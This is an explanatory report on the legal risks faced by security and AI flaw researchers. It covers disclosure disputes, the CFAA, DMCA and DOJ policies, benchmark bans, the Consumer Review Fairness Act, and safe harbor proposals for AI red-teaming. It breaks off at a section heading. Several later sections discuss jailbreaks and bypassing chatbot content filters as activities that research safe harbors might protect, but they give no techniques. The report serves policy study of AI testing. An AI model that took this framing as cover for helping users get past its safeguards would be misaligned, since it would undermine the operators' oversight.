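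Cisco had a reasonable objection to how Lynn had disclosed the flaw. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), the company said it did not object to his having found it. Cisco had helped to prepare another version of the talk that described the flaw without the code an attacker might use. However, it announced that it would send customers a security advisory within a day to clear up the confusion Lynn had caused. Customers might have waited longer for that advisory if Lynn had kept quiet.

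### The Boston transit students

Three undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried harder to avoid a dispute. Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa had worked out how anyone with a magnetic card writer could ride the Boston subway for free. About a week before they were due to speak at the DEF CON conference in August 2008, they met with the transit agency and gave it a confidential report. They also planned to leave key details out of the talk.

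The agency sued the students without warning less than 48 hours before the presentation, according to EFF, which represented them. It claimed the talk would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by helping others evade fares. At a special Saturday hearing, a judge ordered the students not to share anything that would materially help someone "circumvent or otherwise attack the security" of the fare cards, as JOLT Digest's *Mass. Bay Transp. Auth. v. Anderson* records. The order was to last ten days, so the students had to cancel the talk.

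The order did little to keep the attack secret. The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the agency's public court filing contained enough detail for someone to repeat the attack.

On 19 August another judge lifted the order because the agency was unlikely to win its CFAA claim. The agency had asked that the students be kept silent for five more months, the time it expected repairs to take. It had good reason to want to prevent months of free rides, but the CFAA concerns access to computers, and the students were only going to give a talk. According to EFF, the two sides agreed to work together on the fare system after the lawsuit ended.

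The students had first reported privately, as companies ask researchers to do, but still ended up in court. To be safe, a researcher needed a promise from the system's owner before testing began.

### How companies began to invite reports

Security researchers and software companies had argued for years over when to publish vulnerabilities. Some researchers announced them at once to force a repair, and companies complained that this helped attackers. A post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog describes coordinated disclosure as the compromise that emerged. By 2005 Microsoft was asking people to keep details private until it had a chance to release a fix. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told eWeek that this could favour vendors too much, because they decided when to act.

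Companies increasingly published an address for reports and rules for testing, and some offered rewards, as Google has through its main bounty programme since 2010. Two international standards gave organisations a common procedure. ISO 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing information about vulnerabilities, and ISO 30111 covers investigating and repairing them. The standards do not protect researchers from legal action. Only lawmakers, prosecutors and the people who could sue could provide that protection.

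### The federal order to publish disclosure policies

In September 2020 the US government required its civilian agencies to make such a promise. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, issued by the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives fear of legal action as one reason. Agencies had a reputation for being defensive or litigious, and many of their websites carried stern warnings against unauthorised use. CISA thought that some people who found vulnerabilities might therefore not report them.

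Each agency had 180 days to publish a policy. In it, the agency had to authorise good-faith research, promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over it, accept anonymous reports, and open testing to the general public, including non-US citizens. The policy could begin with a single system but had to cover everything the agency had on the internet within two years.

The directive also protects publication. An agency may ask a researcher to wait a reasonable, limited time before telling others about a vulnerability, but may not otherwise try to stop them. It may not pass the report to the government process for deciding whether to keep a vulnerability secret for the government's own use, so researchers can expect the agency to use their report to repair the system.

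The directive's protection has gaps. The agency itself judges whether a researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The directive also excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems, and it does not bind state bodies such as Boston's transit agency.

Agencies must send CISA quarterly figures on how many reports they receive, how many are valid and how long repairs take. These figures can show whether an agency deals with reports promptly, but not how much the directive reduced fear of reporting, because nobody counted the people who had stayed silent before it.

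### The Section 1201 exemption for security research

Section 1201 has always contained an exception for security testing, but it applies only when the owner or operator of the computer authorises the test. In October 2015 the Librarian of Congress used the three-yearly review to grant a broader, temporary exemption that did not require the manufacturer's permission. It covered consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and some implanted medical devices. Researchers had to wait a year before they could use the exemption for most of these.

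The first version of the exemption also required researchers to break no other law, including the CFAA. This made it least useful to the researchers who most needed it, because if a company could show that they had broken another law, even a minor one, they also lost their defence under Section 1201.

The Librarian removed the list of device types in 2018 and the condition about other laws in 2021. Researchers can now bypass a lock on software if they have lawfully acquired the device it runs on, or if the owner or operator of the system permits the test. Their sole purpose must be good-faith security research, and they must work in an environment designed to avoid harm. They are still liable if they break other laws, but they no longer lose the exemption for doing so.

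For example, a researcher who buys a used bedside monitor may decrypt its dosing assistant to find out whether an attacker could change a patient's dose. The exemption less clearly allows them to check whether the assistant miscalculates children's doses on its own, because that is a safety flaw but may not be a security flaw. The Register of Copyrights has declined to read the exemption more broadly.

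### The Justice Department's charging policy

On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department directed federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The department defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. The definition closely follows the wording of the Section 1201 exemption.

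Someone who finds a security flaw in a company's website and then demands money to keep quiet is not acting in good faith under the policy, even if they call it research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the section advises against the charge, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General before bringing it.

The policy also says that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. One of its examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which the academics in *Sandvig v. Barr* had wanted to do.

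The policy's practical effect is uncertain. Lisa Monaco, then the Deputy Attorney General, said that the department had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. If so, the main benefit was to reassure researchers. An article on JD Supra, a legal analysis website, also questioned whether prosecutors would behave differently, and noted that the policy does not affect civil claims. So a company can still sue under the CFAA, as the Boston transit agency did. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) adds that the policy does not affect state anti-hacking laws, some of which are even broader. The department can also replace the policy, as it did the 2014 policy.

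### What a safe harbor clause promises

A company can remove some of the remaining risk by promising not to use its own legal rights against researchers. The nonprofit project disclose.io publishes free wording for such a promise. Its model clause, *Safe Harbor*, applies to research that follows the company's disclosure policy.

Suppose an online pharmacy adopts the clause, and a researcher finds that changing one digit in a web address opens another customer's prescription.

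| Part of the clause | What the pharmacy promises | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking laws | The research is authorised, and the pharmacy will not start or support legal action over accidental, good-faith breaches of the policy | Deliberate breaches |
| Anti-circumvention laws | The research is authorised, and the pharmacy will not sue over bypassing technical controls | Locks on software that another company owns |
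| Terms of service | The pharmacy waives, "on a limited basis", any terms that would interfere with security research | How far the waiver extends |
| Lawsuits by other people | The pharmacy will "take steps to make it known" that the researcher followed the policy | Who pays for the researcher's lawyer |
| Researcher's duties | None; the researcher must obey the law and ask before going further if unsure | Whether the pharmacy will agree that the researcher complied |

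The authorisation protects the researcher better than a promise not to sue. The CFAA forbids access without authorisation, so if the pharmacy gave permission, a prosecutor would also struggle to show that the researcher broke the law. If the pharmacy only promised not to sue, the access may still be unauthorised. disclose.io makes this distinction in its grading system, where Level 4 (*Full Safe Harbor*) requires explicit permission to test.

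Neither the Section 1201 exemption nor the Justice Department's policy protects a researcher from a claim for breach of contract, but the company that wrote the contract can give up that claim by waiving its terms of service.

Protection also depends on what the researcher does after finding the fault. Under disclose.io's full model policy, researchers must access only as much data as they need to prove the vulnerability, and must stop and report at once if they come across personal data. A researcher who opens one prescription and reports it has a good claim to protection, but one who downloads a thousand to show the problem's severity probably does not.

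The pharmacy can waive only its own rights. If its website runs on another company's servers, that company can still object, and so can the customer whose prescription the researcher saw. disclose.io states that the clause does not bind third parties.

The model clause also lists only some of the laws a company might use against a researcher. It omits defamation, as well as copyright infringement and trade secrets, which Cisco and ISS raised against Lynn. A researcher could quote in court the pharmacy's statement that it considers the research "lawful", but a judge would not have to agree.

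The clause also does not expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open. Walmart's policy promises this and promises not to sue, but it does not explicitly authorise testing. GitHub, which hosts software projects, authorises research that follows its policy and promises not to report accidental or good-faith violations to the police. It also promises not to give a researcher's name to anyone else without written permission. A researcher therefore has to read each company's policy closely, even though many use the same phrases. disclose.io also offers a shorter version, *Simple Safe Harbor*, which covers most of the same points in plainer language.

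### When a safe harbor comes with a gag clause

A company can protect researchers from lawsuits and still stop them from publishing. The post on Schneier on Security warns that bug bounties have changed disclosure because some require researchers to accept contract terms.

Procter & Gamble's policy combines legal protection with limits on disclosure. It uses much of disclose.io's safe harbor almost word for word, but allows public disclosure only with the company's written permission. McKesson, which distributes medicines, bars participants in its programme from telling anyone outside the company what they found. Apple's rule is milder. Researchers lose their reward if they publish before Apple releases a fix, but the rule does not require permanent silence.

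Companies can justify secrecy while a vulnerability remains unfixed, since a public report could help attackers. Once it is fixed, that reason mostly disappears, and publication lets other companies check for the same mistake. A permanent ban on publication also reduces the pressure to fix the vulnerability at all, because the company knows the researcher cannot warn its customers.

Researchers may therefore have to choose between a safe harbor and the right to publish. People who test federal systems do not face this choice, because the CISA directive requires agencies to authorise the research and allows them to request only a limited delay before publication.

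### Are researchers still afraid?

Xiao and Sellars (2025) judge in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that the risks from the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service have become better understood and, in some respects, considerably smaller. But they have not gone away. Park and Albert (2024) treat computer crime, copyright, Section 1201 and contract as separate legal risks in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, and also discuss the risk of publishing code that other people may misuse.

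The best evidence about researchers' fear comes from the interviews in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026). Park and Thomas spoke to 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades, and to eight lawyers and other professionals who had together supported thousands of researchers. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026, after the Justice Department changed its policy and the Librarian widened the Section 1201 exemption.

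*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that some participants had abandoned projects, avoided whole areas of research or withheld findings because of legal risk. Others had carried on regardless. Some kept collections of vulnerabilities that they were afraid to report. A stranger offered one of them a large sum for the collection and the researcher's silence. The researcher refused but admitted considering it. Such silence leaves vulnerabilities unrepaired and the public exposed, and criminals may try to buy or steal the collections.

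Participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, because essential research often involves breaking a system's terms of service. The CFAA came second and the DMCA third. Some said the DMCA's Section 1201 exemption did not fully remove their worries. The official reforms therefore dealt mainly with the CFAA and the DMCA, and left contract law, the most common concern, to companies' voluntary promises.

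Legal threats can also work when the case is weak. One lawyer told the interviewers that companies often backed down as soon as a lawyer appeared for the researcher. This suggests that some companies never expected to win, but a researcher without a lawyer may not find that out. University lawyers did not always fill this role, since their job is to protect the university. Participants who had worked in both industry and academia generally felt safer in industry.

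The study does not show how common these experiences are, because Park and Thomas looked for people who had faced legal risks and would have missed researchers who had never had trouble. Some of the incidents also happened long before the reforms. Participants thought that legal threats were becoming more political, but the study did not measure whether they were. Still, several of the protections depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance, and Pisaniello and colleagues report that researchers were unsure whether the protections would last.

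### Permission by law

Governments continue to encourage voluntary protection. In July 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands published joint advice on how software vendors should run disclosure programmes, including wording for a safe harbor (*Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's newsletter). The advice protects researchers only if a vendor follows it.

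Latvia is considering giving researchers legal permission that would not depend on each company's goodwill. On 29 July 2026, its defence ministry opened a public consultation on changes to its cybersecurity law, according to another issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). The draft would expressly allow researchers to probe the systems of essential and important service providers and of critical infrastructure operators, but they could access data "only to the extent necessary for vulnerability discovery".

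Under such a law, students who found a fault in a covered transit system could test it without waiting for the operator to publish a policy. But the permission would apply only to organisations that the cybersecurity law regulates. To test another company's product, researchers would still need that company's consent or have to rely on whatever protection existing law gave them.

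## What happened to contract bans on reviews and benchmarks?

Contract terms worry security researchers more than any other legal risk, and some software contracts forbid customers to publish any test results. Oracle started this practice in the 1980s, and other database companies followed. Several have dropped the ban since 2021, largely because of competition, but Oracle has kept it. In 2016 Congress voided contract terms that ban reviews by individual customers. That law probably protects someone who publishes an AI system's flaws, but it may not protect the testing that revealed them, and it does little for hospitals and other businesses.

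### How a university benchmark led to a ban

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing products. In 1981 no standard benchmark existed for databases, according to *The Wisconsin Benchmark* by David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. DeWitt was then finishing an experimental database machine and wanted to measure its speed, so he and two colleagues wrote a benchmark. They also ran it on several commercial products and published the results, which showed that Oracle's database was very slow.

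DeWitt recalled that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy" (Dyck, 2002, *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*). The university kept him. Oracle added a licence term that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without its approval. Other vendors copied the term, which became known as the DeWitt clause. In 2008 IBM was still the only major database vendor without one, according to DeWitt and Levine in *Not just correct, but correct and fast*.

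Buyers then had to rely largely on results from vendors. For a comparison published in 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray persuaded vendors to take part by promising not to name their systems. The fastest, which he called "Lean and Mean", handled 400 transactions per second, and the slowest, "Funny", handled one. Like the hospitals that read about error rates in unnamed prescribing systems, buyers learned that some products were far worse than others but not which ones. In 1988 hardware and software vendors began forming a council to set common rules for benchmarks, and from 1993 the council required independent audits.

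Testing by vendors had benefits. In 1985, 100 transactions per second was an excellent result, and by 1995 vendors had reached 10,000. The ban didn't prevent progress on the measure vendors had agreed to compete on. However, DeWitt and Levine report that customers could almost never reproduce the published speeds, and that for ten years the mainstream vendors mostly neglected complex queries, which the main benchmarks did not measure. Independent testers might have exposed that weakness sooner if they had been free to publish.

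Vendors defend the bans mainly by arguing that benchmarking is difficult, so a careless tester can make a good product look slow. Mark Callaghan, a database engineer, agrees in Small Datum's *DeWitt Clause vs the public cloud* (2021), but says that vendors have not always pursued the truth in their own tests either.

The evidence that the clause silenced people comes mainly from its critics. Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, blame it for the many research papers that compare products under pseudonyms such as "DBMS-X", and for comparisons that were never published. Cube's *DeWitt clause or can you benchmark a database* adds that some people don't run a test if they can't publish the result. Neither source counts such cases, and Olsson and Xin were writing for Databricks, a database company that wanted to be compared with its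 rivals.

### Which vendors have dropped the clause?

In November 2021 Databricks announced a record on a standard benchmark and said its product was 2.7 times as fast as its competitor Snowflake's. Snowflake disputed the comparison and published its own figures. During the quarrel both companies changed their terms to allow customers to publish benchmarks.

Databricks added a "DeWitt Embrace Clause". Under it, a competitor that publishes a test of Databricks agrees that Databricks may test the competitor's product and publish the results, even if the competitor's own terms forbid it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a similar clause. SingleStore's *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking* announced the same change and said the company had never used its old ban. PlanetScale prohibited benchmarking in 2022 but has since replaced the ban with conditions, which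 Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* invites other vendors to copy.

Other vendors have kept their bans. Oracle (2026) forbids US federal customers from publishing benchmark results without its written consent. Microsoft (2022) has a similar rule for three editions of its SQL Server database.

| Vendor and date of terms | May customers publish benchmark results? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, federal licence posted March 2026 | Only with consent | Written consent in advance |
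| Microsoft SQL Server 2022, October 2022 | Only with consent | Written approval in advance |
| Google Cloud, as of June 2022 | Only with consent | Tester must also supply details for repeating the test and let Google test the tester's products |
| AWS, as of June 2022 | Yes | Details for repeating the test; AWS may test the tester's products |
| Databricks, as of June 2022 | Yes, except for beta services | Same as AWS |
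| Snowflake, February 2025 | Yes, except for previews | Results to Snowflake reasonably in advance; details for repeating the test |
| PlanetScale, undated | Yes, except for beta features | Fair method; details for repeating the test; PlanetScale may test the tester's products |

The newer terms address the complaint about careless testing without letting the vendor choose which results are published. If a test is bad, the vendor can repeat it and show why. The vendor's right to test the tester's own product in return doesn't burden academics, since they usually have no product to test.

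Snowflake's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) allows customers to publish benchmarks of its AI features but forbids bypassing those features' content filters. A customer could report how often the AI miscalculates a total, but would break the policy by measuring how easily a jailbreak gets past the filters. Oracle's cloud agreement is stricter. With some exceptions, customers need approval even to test speed or look for security vulnerabilities.

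No law forced the vendors to change their terms. Databricks had just set a record and had a strong incentive to invite comparisons. A vendor with a slow product or a secure market position lacks that incentive.

### The ban on reviewing McAfee software

New York State challenged a similar ban in court. Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. Its disks and download page listed "rules and regulations" for installation, which required customers to get the company's consent before disclosing benchmark results or publishing a review. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including Gauntlet, although the company had apparently refused permission. Gauntlet did badly, and the company protested, quoting the clause, according to the court's opinion in *People v. Network Associates, Inc.* on FindLaw.

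New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued in 2002. Pinsent Masons' *New York sues for right to criticise McAfee software* reports his argument that such terms harm the public by censoring discussion of a product's defects. In court the state made the narrower claim that the wording deceived customers. The phrase "rules and regulations" could make them think that a law prohibited reviews. They might also think the ban was part of their contract, although the licence in the box did not mention the ban and stated that the licence was the entire agreement.

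Network Associates answered that nobody had shown the clause had misled or deterred any customer. It also said it had never enforced the clause and that other software companies used similar ones. It had since changed the wording to ask testers only to check that they had the current version. However, the state found a licence printed in September 2001 that still restricted publication of benchmarks.

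In January 2003 Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for the state. She accepted that the "rules", read plainly, were just the ones printed below the phrase, but found that customers who also read the licence could reasonably conclude that someone other than the company had imposed them. The state did not have to show that anyone had been deceived, because the law prohibited wording that could deceive. She ordered the company to stop selling software with the clause and to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting reviews again. Virus Bulletin's *NAI lands itself a hefty fine* (2003) was premature. The state wanted 50 cents for each copy sold, but Shafer postponed any penalty until the company had counted the copies.

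The ruling allowed a regulator to act on a contract's wording without proof that it had silenced anyone, much as the SEC can with agreements that impede whistleblowers. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) called the decision novel and a warning to software vendors. But the case depended heavily on careless drafting. Another vendor could put the same ban in the licence itself and leave out the phrase "rules and regulations". Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* points out that the court called the clause unenforceable without explaining why. The decision also came from a trial court, so other courts did not have to follow it.

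### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

Congress later dealt with bans on reviews directly. In November 2015, a Senate committee held a hearing on businesses that used contracts to silence honest reviewers, according to ZwillGen's *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*. The resulting law, the *Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016*, covers every kind of product, not just software.

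The act applies to a "form contract", which has standardised terms, accompanies the sale or lease of goods or services, and gives an individual no meaningful chance to negotiate. It excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors. The act protects any "covered communication", meaning a written, oral or pictorial review, "performance assessment" or similar analysis of the seller's goods, services or conduct. The person making it must be an individual who is party to the contract.

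A term is void from the start if it prohibits or restricts such a communication, or imposes a penalty or fee for it. A term that transfers the intellectual property in a review to the company is also void, though the company may still take a non-exclusive licence to use the review. Ifrah Law explains that some companies had claimed to own their customers' reviews and then used copyright law to have bad ones taken down.

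Companies can still sue for defamation, and legal duties of confidentiality remain in force. A contract may also forbid a customer to disclose:

- trade secrets, or commercial or financial information obtained from someone and considered confidential
- personnel, medical or law enforcement records, where disclosure would clearly invade someone's privacy
- material that is unlawful, harassing, sexually explicit, clearly false or misleading, or objectionable on certain other grounds
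- viruses or other potentially damaging computer code.

Offering a contract with a void term is itself unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act, and state attorneys general and other authorised state consumer protection officers can too. The text does not give customers a right to sue, but a customer who is sued can argue that the term is void. From March 2017 the act also applied to contracts already in effect, whereas health record vendors could keep old gag clauses until the contracts were next renewed.

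In 2019, the FTC brought its first cases solely under the act, including settlements with a heating and air-conditioning contractor, a flooring company and a horseback-riding business. Washington State also used the act against Allure Esthetic, a chain of cosmetic surgery clinics that had made patients sign agreements restricting negative reviews. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the agreements were unlawful, and the company later agreed to pay $5 million to settle that claim and others. These cases concerned customers' opinions of local services, not technical tests of software.

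The act has not removed every such term from software licences. Microsoft's 2022 ban on disclosing benchmarks covers SQL Server Express, a free edition that individuals can download. If a free licence counts as part of selling a product, the ban appears to be void for those individuals, but they would not learn that from reading the licence.

### Can a user publish an AI system's flaws?

The act does not mention AI, so a court could disagree with the following reading of how it affects chatbot terms.

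Suppose a researcher with a personal chatbot subscription asks five hundred questions about children's fever medicine and publishes an article, with screenshots, reporting the share of wrong doses. The researcher had to accept the company's standard terms or go without the product. The results are a performance assessment and the screenshots are pictorial, so a term prohibiting the article would very probably be void under the act. Kelley Drye's *Don't Like Negative Reviews* does not discuss AI, but it supports this conclusion because it reads the act as prohibiting website terms that ban customers' reviews.

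Free accounts are less clearly covered, because the contract must be used in the course of selling or leasing something. The researcher could argue that the free version exists to attract paying subscribers, and the company could reply that the researcher bought nothing.

The exceptions matter more for some flaws than for others. Answers that a chatbot gives to the public are hardly trade secrets, but a company might argue that its hidden instructions are. If an image generator produces sexual images of real people, a contract can forbid users to publish the images, but probably not a sober description of the flaw. A company might also argue that a working jailbreak is "potentially damaging" computer code, though that argument is weaker for a jailbreak written in ordinary English than for a script that automates an attack.

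### What if the test broke the terms?

The act protects communication but doesn't cover how the customer obtained the information. A ban on jailbreaking or automated queries restricts testing, so the act probably wouldn't void it. The researcher could publish the article, but it would also be evidence that they had broken the terms, and the company could close their account for that reason.

The researcher has a better argument against a broad ban on "unsolicited safety testing", such as OpenAI's. The act voids any term that "restricts the ability" of a customer to make a performance assessment, and nobody can assess a chatbot's safety without testing it. A court might accept this argument if the researcher asked the chatbot plain questions about medicine, but would be less likely to accept it if the researcher attacked the safeguards, which the company has a separate reason to forbid.

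A company could also close a researcher's account after an embarrassing article without citing a breach. The act forbids terms that penalise reviews, but a term that lets the company ban anyone for any reason doesn't mention reviews. The researcher would have to persuade a regulator or court that the company had used that term to penalise publication.

The act is most useful against bans on publishing, which the major AI companies seldom impose on ordinary users. Their bug bounties do require secrecy, but the act may not cover those agreements, because the company is paying for the participant's work instead of selling a product and could also call the participant an independent contractor.

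### Does the act cover business customers?

A hospital that buys an AI system is not an "individual", so the act does not protect it, even if the seller refused to negotiate. The same limit helps explain why DeWitt clauses have survived, since most buyers of large commercial databases are organisations. A self-employed developer who accepts a company's standard business terms in their own name may be covered, because the definition does not require personal use. A researcher who uses a university's account may not be covered if the university is the party to the contract.

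A pharmacist who sees the hospital's system recommend triple the correct dose usually has no contract with the system's seller, so the act does not protect the pharmacist from the hospital's confidentiality rules. It also excludes employment contracts. The pharmacist could ask the same question through a personal chatbot account and publish the answer, but the public version might not make the same error.

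## Which protections for AI flaw reporting exist or are proposed?

The Consumer Review Fairness Act may protect a researcher who publishes examples of a chatbot giving wrong doses, but the company can still object to how the researcher tested it. Since 2024, researchers and bug bounty companies have proposed several ways to protect the testing too, most of which depend on AI companies making voluntary promises. The broadest commitment companies have already made, in a European code of practice, covers only selected evaluators and the most serious risks.

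### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

In the 2024 paper that compared seven developers' policies, Longpre and colleagues also presented the first detailed design for protecting AI flaw reporting. They proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. The promise would cover research on safety and trustworthiness as well as conventional security, so it would protect a test of whether a chatbot misstates medicine doses for children. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work.

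Researchers usually need an account to test a chatbot, unlike a router, which they can buy and keep testing after a dispute with the manufacturer. An AI company that has promised never to sue can therefore still end a study by closing the researcher's account. The Register of Copyrights made much the same point when she recommended against the AI exemption in 2024.

Account protection wouldn't be enough on its own either, since a company could leave the account open and sue for breach of contract. Researchers may also fear losing the chance of a job at the company they study, as Longpre mentioned in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*. Neither promise addresses that fear, and a safe harbor hardly could, because a company doesn't have to explain why it hired someone else.

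The proposal's supporters soon took it to lawmakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that Congress encourages companies to offer bug bounties and protect security research, but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. Stanford HAI's February 2025 policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority.

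### Who decides who counts as a researcher?

A safe harbor protects researchers much less if the company can decide afterwards that they acted in bad faith. In May 2026, Anthropic's public bounty rules still let it make that decision, although it said it would generally presume good faith if researchers followed the rules.

Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways to give outsiders a say in company decisions about researchers' accounts. Trusted outside bodies, such as universities, could vet researchers before they start, or independent reviewers could hear appeals from researchers whose accounts the company had closed. Vetting would prevent interruptions to a study and could help researchers who know nobody at the company. But someone has to pay for it, and a researcher without a university might struggle to find a body willing to vouch for them. Appeals require no paperwork from researchers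 whose accounts are never closed, but a student could lose months waiting for a decision.

One objection to a safe harbor is that bad actors would claim protection too. Someone who wants instructions for a nerve agent can claim to be testing whether the chatbot refuses. Supporters reply that protection depends on what people do, not what they call themselves. HackerOne states in its guide *Safe Harbor* that research conducted for extortion, for example, is not in good faith and gets no protection.

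This reply works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. Before suing, a company has time to check whether the person reported the flaw, demanded money or passed the instructions to others. An abuser who never reports anything would not qualify for protection. But a company's monitoring may have to suspend an account within seconds, because the user could get the instructions before anyone has looked into their motives.

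That is a good reason to vet people in advance when the subject is as dangerous as nerve agents, but a weak reason to suspend someone who asks about fever medicine, because a criminal gains almost nothing from a chatbot's wrong answers about doses. A company could automatically protect accounts for low-risk tests and require approval for a short list of dangerous subjects.

### The 2025 proposal for flaw disclosure

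A researcher with full legal protection still has to know what to report and to whom. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. Its 34 authors, who came from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, judged that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lagged far behind flaw reporting in software security.

One proposal is a standard flaw report, which would let a company reproduce a problem and judge its urgency without a long correspondence. Another is rules of engagement, which would set out how researchers should behave during a test. These rules could also reduce arguments about good faith. If they state what a researcher must do after finding personal data, the company has less room to decide whether the researcher acted in good faith after it has seen an embarrassing result.

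The paper also proposes that AI companies run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties but open to a much broader range of flaws, with a legal safe harbour for participants. It calls for shared infrastructure, such as a coordination centre, to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The paper describes this as increasingly urgent because jailbreaks and other flaws often transfer from one company's model to another's. For example, if several chatbots confuse the same two strengths of fever medicine, a researcher who has tested only one of them may not know whom else to warn.

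Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, for example, accepts some flaws beyond conventional security, though not jailbreaks.

Anthropic's public bounty is narrower. It covers the company's infrastructure and code, and its May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. The company invites people to email such problems to a separate address. A researcher who emailed a report of the wrong doses would be doing what Anthropic asks, but might not be covered by its promise not to sue. That promise applies to efforts to "research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with this Policy", and the policy treats wrong answers separately.

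### HackerOne's AI safe harbor, clause by clause

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne published standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. HackerOne lists the 2025 proposal among the recommendations it followed, and its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, was one of the proposal's 34 authors. HackerOne also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI testing and hosts the programmes through which researchers report flaws.

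A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares that good-faith AI research is "authorized activity". Like older safe harbors for security research, this declaration gives a researcher a better defence than a promise not to sue alone would.

The protection covers research on an AI system that the company owns or controls, if the researcher reports the research to the company while its programme is active. Someone who posts the wrong doses online and never reports them to the company probably gets no protection. It is unclear whether someone who tests during the programme but reports after it closes is protected.

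The company then exempts the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service or usage policy that might interfere with it. For the dosing study, this should waive a ban on "unsolicited safety testing" or automated questions. The statement does not define the limit, so a researcher planning to send a very large number of requests would be wise to ask first.

The company then promises not to take legal action against the researcher or report them. The promise expressly covers bypassing technological measures that protect the AI system, which addresses Section 1201 and most jailbreaks. If someone else sues, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information. The company doesn't offer to pay for a lawyer.

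To meet the definition of good-faith AI research, a researcher must be testing, evaluating, investigating or correcting a potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". They must also work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to make the system or its users safer. "Unintended outcome" is the most important addition because it clearly covers errors such as a wrong dose, even if no attacker could exploit them.

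HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research covers access to a computer "solely" for testing, investigating or correcting a flaw. Its AI definition also leaves out "solely", so a doctoral student who wants a publication as well should find it easier to meet.

The statement gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition, including withholding findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data, doing unnecessary damage, and reverse engineering or duplicating the system to build a competing product. Excluding this last kind of conduct protects the companies' main commercial secret without preventing researchers from studying how a model behaves.

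The adopting company cannot give permission on behalf of others. If a hospital adopts the statement for a patient chatbot that runs on another company's model, a researcher has the hospital's permission to test the chatbot but may still break the model company's terms by doing so.

The statement doesn't promise to keep the researcher's account open. A researcher could argue that a company can't punish a breach of terms it has waived, but many companies' terms also let them close accounts for other reasons or for none. The statement also doesn't give the researcher a right to publish, so the researcher may tell the public only if and when the programme's own disclosure rules allow it.

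HackerOne's guide goes further than the statement on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. According to *Safe Harbor*, the company should not decide this alone. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in the field, and the company should not withdraw protection retroactively. These principles are sensible, but they appear in HackerOne's explanation, not in the text that the company adopts. A researcher could cite them in a dispute, though a court might give them less weight than the adopted text.

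### Which companies have adopted it?

HackerOne did not name any adopters when it launched the statement. Its announcement listed well-known customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs, but only as users of its platform in general (HackerOne, 2026). Participating companies can display a banner on their HackerOne profile (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*), so researchers have to check each programme's page.

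Anthropic does not seem to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor by early May 2026. On 7 May, the field for it in HackerOne's policy records was blank for both Anthropic's public bounty and the older disclosure programme that the company was closing that day. The older programme did have HackerOne's safe harbor for conventional security research. Anthropic may have adopted the AI safe harbor since then, and it has its own promise not to sue over security research.

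HackerOne applies its security safe harbor to new programmes unless they opt out, but a company must opt in to the AI version. HackerOne recommends opting in, and only its staff can switch the setting off afterwards. Opting in doesn't add systems to a programme, so a company could display the banner while leaving out its most widely used chatbot.

### The request to the Justice Department

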